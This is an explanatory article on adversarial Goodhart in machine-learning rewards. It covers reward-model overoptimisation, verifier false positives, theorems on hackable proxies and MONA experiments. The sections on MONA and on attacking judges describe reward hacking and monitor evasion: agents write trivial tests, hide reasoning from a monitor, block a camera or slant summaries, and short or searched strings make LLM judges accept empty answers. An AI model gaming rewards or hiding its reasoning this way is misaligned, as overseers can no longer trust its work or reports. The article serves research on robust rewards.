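# Adversarial Goodhart experiments: optimisers that attack the reward signal directly

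## What adversarial Goodhart is, and the two kinds of reward

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In adversarial Goodhart, an optimiser (a person, a company or a machine-learning system) exploits the difference between what a score measures and what its designers wanted from it. Machine learning is especially vulnerable because training is a search for high scores. Researchers therefore provoke the failure on purpose, partly to find out which kinds of score still work under attack.

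Adversarial Goodhart experiments involve three quantities. The proxy is the measured score that the optimiser raises. The true objective is what the designer wants, and the proxy should track it. The gold score is an independent measure of the true objective. Researchers don't use it as a reward, so they can check the proxy against it.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a well-known case from Hanoi under French rule. The authorities wanted fewer rats and paid a bounty for each tail, assuming that a tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed and supply more tails. The proxy was the number of tails, which was counted accurately throughout, and the true objective was a smaller rat population. A gold score would have been a count of live rats by someone who was not paid the bounty.

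The same structure appears in the training of language models. Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's comparisons of two outputs to give any output a numerical score, and then train the language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far such a score can be trusted. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used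 the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Because the gold score in both studies also comes from a model, it can show where a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but not where those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### The four variants

In the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that at least four mechanisms break proxies, and called one of them adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) specified the mechanisms more carefully. The post's examples are about basketball. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, so a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who is shorter. In extremal Goodhart,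 selection pushes the proxy into a region where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, like a person who takes up basketball in order to grow. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals makes the proxy fail, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

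In Manheim and Garrabrant's exact version, a regulator cannot observe its goal, so it keeps only the states of the world where a metric exceeds some threshold. Under what they call adversarial misalignment, an agent also applies selection pressure, knowing that the regulator will select on the metric. In their simplest model, the regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, its goal plus an error term. The agent picks a metric M_A = G_A · X, its own goal multiplied by the same error, and moves first, favouring states where M_A is high. Among those states, the ones with a large positive error are also the ones where the agent's goal does well. The regulator then selects the highest values of M_R, which tend to have large errors, and so delivers what the agent wanted. If the error is normally distributed around zero, the agent's metric is uncorrelated with the agent's goal across all states, and a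 positive correlation appears only among the states the regulator selects.

Their paper also describes cobra effects, named after a story about a bounty on cobras in colonial India. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the adversary by rewarding the agent for the metric, which adds M_R to the agent's existing goal. Hanoi's rat catchers are one example. A language model in training is roughly another, since training pushes it towards the reward. A red-team attacker is closer to adversarial misalignment, because it aims from the start to get a high score for a bad output.

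The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy defines the regressional and extremal variants statistically but the fourth, adversarial, variant in terms of agents. This makes it hard to show that the categories are mutually exclusive or that together they cover everything. The critic later accepted the mixed definitions because the phenomenon seems to defy any single formalism, but still found "adversarial" extremely broad. Manheim replied by citing his paper *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and argued that failures among several agents are all single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

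Manheim and Garrabrant had already conceded that an adversary may work through the other variants, by creating an extremal effect, worsening the regressional effect that is always present, or intervening causally. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) tried to map the four variants onto another classification of safety problems. They could not find one place for the adversarial variant, because an adversary can exploit any difference between proxy and goal.

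"Adversarial" describes how a failure came about, while the other three labels describe the kind of error. A bad output with a high score looks the same whether someone searched for it or found it by accident, so telling the two apart requires facts about the process. Garrabrant's post gives a test for the causal variant: the effect disappears if one samples worlds with a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise it. No equally clear test separates the adversarial variant from the extremal one, and the post even notes that an adversary can more easily manipulate a few worlds with extreme proxy values than all worlds.

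Researchers differ on how much intent "adversarial" implies. Gao and colleagues reserve the word for a policy (the model in training) that actively manipulates the proxy. They judged their own models, from the GPT-3 series, too weak to do this, and attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. Krakovna and Kumar likewise classify a simulated racing boat that circles to hit the same reward blocks as extremal, and tampering with the reward itself as causal. But a definition based on intent is hard to test. Manheim's follow-up post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, has a more usable description, in which an opponent selects the cases where the victim's model of the system performs poorly. Similarly, experiments can define adversarial Goodhart as the failure of a proxy because an optimiser exploits the gap between the proxy and the true objective, whether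 or not the optimiser represents that gap. An exploit is a single output or behaviour that the proxy accepts and the true objective rejects. Under this wider definition, an agent instructed to cheat the scorer is a clear case, and drawing a thousand answers and keeping the one with the highest score is a borderline one.

### How a policy learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy produces an output for a prompt, and some procedure assigns the output a number, called the reward. An update to the policy's weights then makes well-rewarded outputs slightly more probable and poorly rewarded ones slightly less, and the process repeats. The designer's intentions affect training only through the reward.

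A reward is high or low only by comparison with something. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the resulting signal is entirely about how a completion compares with its peers from the same prompt, which is why developers often run GRPO with many samples per prompt. The signal, which practitioners call the advantage, is

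A = (r − m) / (s + ε),

where r is the reward of one output, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard question and the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. If four are accepted, each of them has an advantage of 1. If only one is accepted, its advantage is about 2.6, and the other seven get about −0.4 each. If none is accepted, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. These values are the same if the accepted answer is an exploit, so on a question too hard for the policy to solve honestly, the first exploit gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. (A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation s, which narrows the gap: a single accepted answer gets 0.875, compared with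 0.5 for each of four.) *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, says that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including its mistakes.

### Results and opinions

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, sorts rewards by what computes them. A verifiable reward comes from a deterministic program, and a model-based reward comes from a separate model trained on human preferences or labels. For studying attacks, sorting rewards by what they measure is more useful. An outcome-grounded reward depends on a result that can be checked without judging the output's quality, such as whether an answer matches the key, a program passes its tests, or a player wins the game. A judgment-based reward measures how good a person or a model thinks the output is. People usually expect outcome-grounded rewards to resist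 attack better, because a learned score is an approximation with errors that an optimiser can exploit, while an exact match doesn't depend on a judge who could be persuaded.

Both ways of sorting put most rewards in the same place. They disagree about some awkward cases.

A model-based verifier is a language model that decides whether an answer agrees with a known reference answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes verifiers fine-tuned for this comparison from general models prompted to make it. Both combine the two kinds of reward. The reference answer is fixed in advance, which grounds the reward in outcomes, but the verdict is an opinion, although a narrow one, about whether two expressions mean the same. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict script rejected a correct formula because it was inside a formatting box. The language model o3 accepted the formula,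 but it also gave credit for solution sets that were only partly right. Because the verdict is partly opinion, it would be a mistake to count such a verifier's failures as failures of outcome-based reward in general.

Rubric rewards are judgment-based, even though a formula computes the final score. A judge marks each criterion on a list as met or unmet, and the formula combines these judgments about the output. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls such rewards semi-verifiable.

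Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code and compare its behaviour with what is expected. They are outcome-grounded even when they cover only part of the specification, because a program either passes them or fails. But a program can pass its tests without being correct. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowered models' measured success by as much as 28.9%. Formal proof has the same limit. The proof checker Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, gives the everyday example of a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the right answers without learning anything.

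A resolved forecast is also outcome-grounded. A common rule scores it by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so the score doesn't depend on a reader's impression of the forecast. If the question is loosely worded, though, a person may have to judge what counts as the event. A forecaster with some influence over the event can also score well without foresight, by making the predicted outcome more likely.

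A human rating is judgment-based, however expert the rater. It usually stands in for some other objective, though people tend to treat it as the true one, which it is if the aim is to please the rater. Gao and colleagues mention an early robotics experiment in which labellers rewarded a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. A proxy that predicted those labels perfectly would have learned the same mistake.

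### The outcome and the instrument that reads it

Whether an answer equals one half is a mathematical fact, but the reward comes from software that has to find the answer in a page of text, strip the formatting and compare what remains with a key. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested this software in isolation by rewriting reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning by construction, so that any rejection was an error. Over 307,420 verdicts, four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of inputs. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures on inputs it should have handled.

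Xin's rewrites expose false negatives, which are correct answers that the checker rejects. These slow training and can lower the final result, but they are of little use to an attacker, who needs false positives, or wrong answers that the checker accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs of a given kind that the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi note that the same audit also found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or larger. A policy could collect the reward from this checker with a wrong number, even though the correct answer is definite and not a matter of opinion.

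How an outcome is measured can matter more than which outcome is chosen. Gupta and Joshi report figures from Cai and colleagues for two ways of checking answers to MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language model judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives.

Gupta and Joshi list four places where error enters: a wrong or incomplete reference answer, the extraction of the answer from the text, the checker itself, and any access that lets the policy alter the checker or its surroundings. They also separate random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. A policy cannot learn to trigger random errors, but it can learn to trigger systematic ones if it produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They treat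 specification errors as a separate category. In these, the checker does exactly what its designers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing, so a better checker will not fix the error.

### What an experiment needs

An experiment that claims to show adversarial Goodhart has to rule out several duller explanations. That takes at least the following:

1. A fixed proxy. If developers retrain the reward model or patch the tests halfway through, a change in the exploit rate may come from the new target and not from the optimiser. Xin's results show how far "fixed" has to go, since a configuration setting can alter half the verdicts. Where the policy can write to the checker's files, the proxy includes the file permissions.

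2. An independent gold score. Researchers have to measure the true objective by a route that the optimiser neither sees nor earns reward from. Independence is easy to claim and hard to get, because two language models may share the same blind spots; Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a policy's outputs fooled the gold judge too. Stricter tests are not infallible either. When researchers inspected programs that the original tests of another coding benchmark, MBPP, accepted and extended tests rejected, only about half turned out to be wrong.

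3. A stated search budget. "The proxy resisted attack" means little without the number of attempts. In best-of-n sampling, where the optimiser draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, n is the budget. Gao and colleagues convert it into a distance from the original policy, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. That gives about 6 for a thousand samples and about 10 for sixty thousand. Reinforcement learning covers far more of this distance for a comparable effect, so they advise against using it to compare different methods of search.

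4. A stated level of access. An attacker who sees only final scores has a much harder job than one who can read the reward model's weights, and one who can edit the test files may not need to search at all. Attack success rates from different levels of access do not belong in the same ranking.

5. A control that separates search from unfamiliarity. Suppose an attacker finds a string of odd symbols that a reward model scores highly. The reward model may never have met anything like it, and perhaps it gives high scores to odd strings generally. That would be a failure of extrapolation, which is how *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains extremal Goodhart, and no adversary would be needed. The remedy is to score equally odd inputs that nobody selected with the proxy's help. If the proxy accepts them just as often, the search added nothing.

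Studies that train a policy need a further baseline, because training can change a model for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse.

Studies that tell an agent to cheat have to distinguish following that instruction from a tendency to cheat without it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) trains a detector on the Terminal-Wrench dataset, which records whether the agent in each run received a reward, whether it used an exploit to get it, and whether it had been told to look for one. The paper's cleaned version contains 2,386 runs in which agents told to look for exploits used one to get the reward, 1,164 in which agents with the same instructions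 solved the task legitimately, and 2,352 from agents without those instructions. The dataset's makers kept only legitimate successes in the last group, so those runs are a good contrast for training a detector but cannot show how often an agent cheats without being told to.

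## What theory predicts about searching for a proxy's errors

Developers usually report a proxy's average accuracy, meaning the share of sampled outputs on which it agrees with a gold score. An optimiser searches for outputs on which the two disagree, and may need to find only one.

Suppose that a share e of the outputs a model writes for some task are exploits. Each independent draw misses them with probability 1 − e, so n draws all miss with probability (1 − e)^n, and the chance of finding at least one exploit is

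1 − (1 − e)^n.

If a fraction e of outputs are exploits, the chance that 1,000 random draws include at least one is about 63% for e = 0.001 and about 1% for e = 0.00001. If exploits were the only errors, the two proxies would be 99.9% and 99.999% accurate, which look almost the same. Even for the worse proxy, a test on 500 random outputs would contain no exploits about 61% of the time. The better proxy is safer only for a fixed number of draws, since 100,000 draws raise its chance of producing an exploit to about 63%.

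Poor accuracy doesn't always mean that optimising a proxy will do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to the true reward of every output. Every score is wrong, but the outputs are still ranked correctly, so picking the highest score does no harm.

The chance that an optimiser keeps an exploit also depends on how often it produces honest solutions. If it stops at the first output that passes a pass/fail check, that output is an exploit with probability e / (e + h), where e is the share of outputs that are exploits and h is the share that are honest solutions and pass. With e = 0.001, the probability is 0.2% on an easy problem where h = 0.5, and 50% on a hard one where h = 0.001. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programs written by two language models, Llama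 3.1 70B and Code Llama 7B. The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks quickly and false positives were more likely on the tasks that remained.

The error rate e also depends on the model being checked. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check, so an error rate measured with last year's model may be too low for this year's. Adding language-model judges doesn't reliably help, since judges with the same blind spots can make a wrong answer more likely to get through.

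### An attacker that learns from the scores

The formula assumes that each draw is independent of the ones before it. A directed attacker uses the scores from earlier attempts to choose its next one, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs.

An exploit might need five features at once, each of which appears independently in a tenth of ordinary outputs. All five appear together in one output in 100,000, so blind sampling takes 100,000 tries on average to find the exploit. The exploit is just as rare if the score rises a little with each feature, but an attacker can then find the features one at a time, keeping those already found. That takes about ten tries per feature, or fifty in total.

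A pass/fail check gives no such hints, because four features out of five score the same as none. This favours many outcome-grounded rewards, but only loosely, because a test suite that reports the fraction of tests passed gives partial credit, and a developer can limit a judge to answering yes or no.

Training updates reinforce whatever scored well, so an exploit can become more common with each update. If its frequency doubles ten times, it goes from one output in 100,000 to about one in a hundred. Wahi therefore distinguishes between sampling from a fixed generator and repeatedly revising a model or prompt against a fixed evaluator. He describes a production system in which one prompt revision raised the pass rate for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's actual job was to identify defects, and its precision at that did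 not change.

Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting model, measured by KL divergence, to try to limit the damage from a flawed reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this works depends on how common very large errors in the reward are. If they are rare enough (light tails), loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. If they are more common (heavy tails), some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future rewards may differ. A pass/fail reward rules out this failure because it cannot exceed 1, but a policy can still use an exploit to get that 1 every time.

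### Whether an imperfect reward can be safe

Perhaps some proxies have no errors worth searching for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an imperfect reward could be safe in this sense. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward, and J₂(π) for the same quantity under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

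J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' values can also be either unhackable or hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

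These cases are safe only if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can randomise, the first proxy fails too. For example, one robot might always clean the kitchen and clean the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic, 60% of the time. The second robot scores higher on the proxy (0.6 against 0.5), even though the owner's value is higher for the first (1.5 against 0.6).

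Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two such non-constant sums rank some policies differently, they must rank at least one pair in opposite orders somewhere in a continuous range of policies. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or nearly deterministic, are considered. But for a finite list of policies that don't all behave equivalently, there is always an unhackable, non-constant proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward.

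The theorem applies to outcome rewards as well as to reward models. A test suite that leaves out one requirement is an imperfect reward, just as a reward model is, and both are hackable if the policy can vary its behaviour continuously. Any advantage of outcome rewards must therefore come from their exploits being harder to find.

Calling a proxy hackable is also a weak criticism, because the definition treats both directions alike. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only mismatch is that some strange policy has a low proxy score and does a great deal of good. The paper notes that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. It calls its definition arguably too strict and says that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw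 and colleagues, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than the reference policy. This is closer to what an experiment can measure, which is whether a model trained against the proxy ends up worse than it started.

### The argument for outcomes

The case for outcome-grounded rewards can be set out in five steps:

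1. A judge computes its score from features of the output, including its length, tone and vocabulary.
2. Some of these features can change while the quality of the work stays the same, so an optimiser can raise the score by changing only them.
3. Whether an answer is right, or a program works, does not depend on how the text reads.
4. Persuasive writing therefore earns nothing from an outcome-grounded reward, and the optimiser has to produce the result.
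5. Producing the result is the true objective, or close to it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the prompt that copied its judge's vocabulary is a small example of the second. The fifth step fails when tests are incomplete, but some advantage remains, because an attacker has to find the particular gap in the tests and can't rely on a general skill at sounding right.

The third step is true of the outcome but not always of the reward, because an agent that can act may be able to change the output of the test runner, sensor or scoreboard. Manheim and Garrabrant call the basic move metric manipulation: someone changes the measure directly without advancing the goal, like a teacher who alters grades. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction for trained agents. They separate reward gaming, where the agent exploits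 a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward, such as the observation the reward depends on, the code, or the part of memory that stores the number. They give the example of Super Mario World, which lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game and so, in theory, write in a higher score.

A better reward model can in principle fix gaming, but tampering may require more secure software and hardware around the reward. Grounding the reward in an outcome removes one source of gaming, the judge's susceptibility to style, but doesn't prevent tampering. Judgment-based rewards are no safer from tampering, because they are also stored on a computer. So where tampering is easy, outcome-based rewards lose their advantage, but this doesn't by itself show that judgment-based rewards are better.

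### The argument against optimising outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) go further in *MONA* (short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). They argue that optimising for outcomes over many steps can itself be the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it. If a strange first move leads to a high reward ten moves later, training reinforces it, whether or not anyone understands why it worked. This helps in Go, because winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward is flawed, the same process can find a plan that exploits the flaw, and a human overseer may see nothing wrong with any of its steps.

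Their remedy changes what each action gets credit for. Let r be the reward that arrives immediately and a the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary training maximises r plus all expected future rewards. MONA maximises only

r + a,

and the overseer has to give a without seeing what the action actually led to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from setting up an exploit in step one and collecting in step two. The authors call that a multi-step reward hack, meaning that at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone.

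The experiments used three small environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, had two steps each, and gave both training methods the same rewards. In those two, the methods differed only in the span over which the agent collected credit.

In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem, then a program, and was rewarded for the fraction of the tests the program passed. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times and a wrong program that passed it. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Averaged over ten runs of each method, its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its score on held-out tests was lower. The setup was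 somewhat odd, because the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and a penalty on long code made the shortcut more attractive.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made the decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.4. MONA agents averaged about that. Ordinary agents scored higher in all five runs, with almost no penalties from a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. They had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and their performance fell sharply when the researchers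 swapped the nationalities.

The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one run they accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid them.

The third environment was a four-by-four grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push in only one box. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the released data for neural-network agents. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9% respectively.

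These results don't show that an overseer's approval is hard to fool. In the grid, the researchers computed the approval from a policy that was optimal for the true objective, so the overseer already knew the right answer. In the other two environments, the methods differed in the span of credit but used the same kind of reward. In a further experiment on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues changed the kind of reward by replacing the overseer's forecast with an actual outcome. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made a decision, and the result of that decision became the approval. The hacking came back, even though the agent was still optimising only one step ahead. It had learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would make the decisions that were rewarded.

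That result also weakens the third step of the argument for outcomes. The reward depended on a checkable decision, but persuasion was still highly rewarded because the text affected the outcome through a reader who could be swayed.

### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA tends, by design, to earn less measured reward, and some of the lost reward would have come from good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found Move 37, the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that experts at first thought was a blunder. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

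MONA also does nothing about exploits that take a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about one action at a time to win approval. Liang and colleagues, whose work the MONA paper discusses, recommend nearly the reverse approach to flattery. They want to show overseers the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. The two proposals address different attacks. Knowing the consequences helps an overseer who might fall for a pleasant answer, but it also lets an agent that can arrange the consequences manipulate the rating again.

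Getting good approval is also a problem. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid environment with classifiers trained on examples. The best run had no reward hacking, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. These were short pilots, mostly with a single random seed, and the best run had 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original. As Heath says, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the lack of hacking is not much evidence of safety.

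### A prediction that experiments can test

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different optimisers. If an optimiser only writes an answer, and nothing it writes affects how the scoring works, outcomes should be harder to exploit than judges. With the same budget and access, attackers should find fewer exploits of an answer check than of a judge, and those they find should lie in the parser or in gaps in the tests. If the optimiser can also act on the system that scores it, this advantage should shrink or disappear. Such actions include editing files, blocking sensors, writing the tests and influencing whoever produces the outcome, so even an agent that only outputs text may be able to take them.

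A direct test would keep the task, model and budget fixed and change only whether the agent can affect the scorer. The prediction would be wrong if outcome checks failed as often as judges when the agent could not affect the scorer, or if they kept their full advantage over judges when it could.

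## Attacks on fixed reward models and language-model judges

The most direct test of a judgment-based reward is to freeze it and look for bad outputs that it scores highly. The attacker may be a person with a list of suspicious inputs, a search program, or another language model in training.

### Short fixed inputs

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, started from a failed training run. The run used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, as a model-based verifier. This judge received a question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and replied YES or NO, which gave a reward of 1 or 0. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that typically introduce a solution, which the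 judge kept accepting.

They then tried ten inputs of this kind on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were stock openings to a solution in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive and they needed no separate gold score. The questions came from five sets, three of them mathematical: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder school problems) and AIME (a competition).

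Averaged over all inputs and question sets, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of these empty responses and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. The commercial models accepted fewer, with GPT-4o at 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet at 12.4% and o1 at 6.0%. Rates varied widely by input and question set. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of MATH problems, but to none of the questions in a set covering many subjects. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH problems and a comma on 1.6%.

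A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses did little to predict how easily it was fooled. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement), but its false-positive rate on the ten inputs was more than four times GPT-4o's. Larger judges were not consistently harder to fool either. Among the Qwen2.5 judges that graded competently, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had the lowest false-positive rates, and the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

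Some common ways of making a judge more careful also proved unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues had the judge reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the rate for the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge could only compare the response with the reference answer, worked better. The 72-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions. Making the judge's task close to plain matching therefore removed most of the errors where answers were short and definite, which partly supports grounding rewards in outcomes.

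### Strings that the judge itself predicts

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, replaced the hand-picked list with a search. It uses the fact that a language model employed as a judge can also write:

1. The program gives the judge a question and a cue for the last step of a solution, and reads off which tokens the judge predicts next.
2. It keeps the 300 likeliest first tokens, extends them, and keeps fewer strings at each length, down to five strings of seven tokens.
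3. It puts every string found along the way into the judge's normal grading prompt, as the entire response.
4. It keeps the strings that turn a NO into a YES, and ranks them by the number of questions on which they do so.

The program collects likely text first and tests it afterwards, without using the verdicts to guide its search. This is closer to sampling from a well-chosen source than to an attack that learns from its scores. Li and colleagues chose the source because a policy in training might plausibly write the same strings. The strings have a perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, between about 1 and 100, compared with between a million and a hundred million for strings found by standard gradient-based attacks.

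They tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the discovered strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions. By the same measure, the ten inputs from Zhao and colleagues averaged between 54% and 72% on three of the sets, and 96.5% on GSM8K. This comparison overstates the advantage of the search, because a question counts as fooled if any string in the pool works, and the pools of discovered strings were much larger (936 strings in one case). The median string worked on 30.3% of questions. If strings succeeded independently, ten of that quality would fool a judge on 97% of questions.

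Replacing the whole response with a short string is also an extreme test. When Li and colleagues instead added the string to the end of a wrong solution, the average false-positive rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a model trained to grade mathematics, and 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B. It was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges and zero for two other specialised judges.

Omni-Judge and Qwen3-30B failed for different reasons. Most of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge imitated the markers that separate speakers in a chat, and filtering out strings with such features cut how often it was fooled on one test pool from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter barely helped Qwen3-30B, whose rate fell from 98.3% to 94.5%. Cleaning the input can't fix Qwen3-30B's problem because ordinary text fooled it too: one everyday word followed by a comma turned between 50% and 87% of its rejections into acceptances, depending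 on the set.

The two papers report very different results for Omni-Judge. On MATH, Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted their ten inputs 23.4% of the time on average, and the most successful one 49.4% of the time. Li and colleagues report that all ten together fooled it on 0.01% of MATH questions. A difference in prompts may explain the gap, because Zhao and colleagues gave each specialised judge its default prompt, while Li and colleagues mention Omni-Judge's own template only for a separate test. If so, a judge's false-positive rate depends on its prompt, much as Xin's results for answer-checking software depended on its configuration.

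### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A model rewarded only for a high score may write better answers instead of exploiting the reward model, so anyone who trains an attacker has to define a bad output. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* when they trained a policy on a reward model's score for three times the length of training that gave the best results. Human judges agreed that the policy's outputs had fooled the reward model in only about 18% to 24% of cases, and many of the other outputs were good answers with small quirks.

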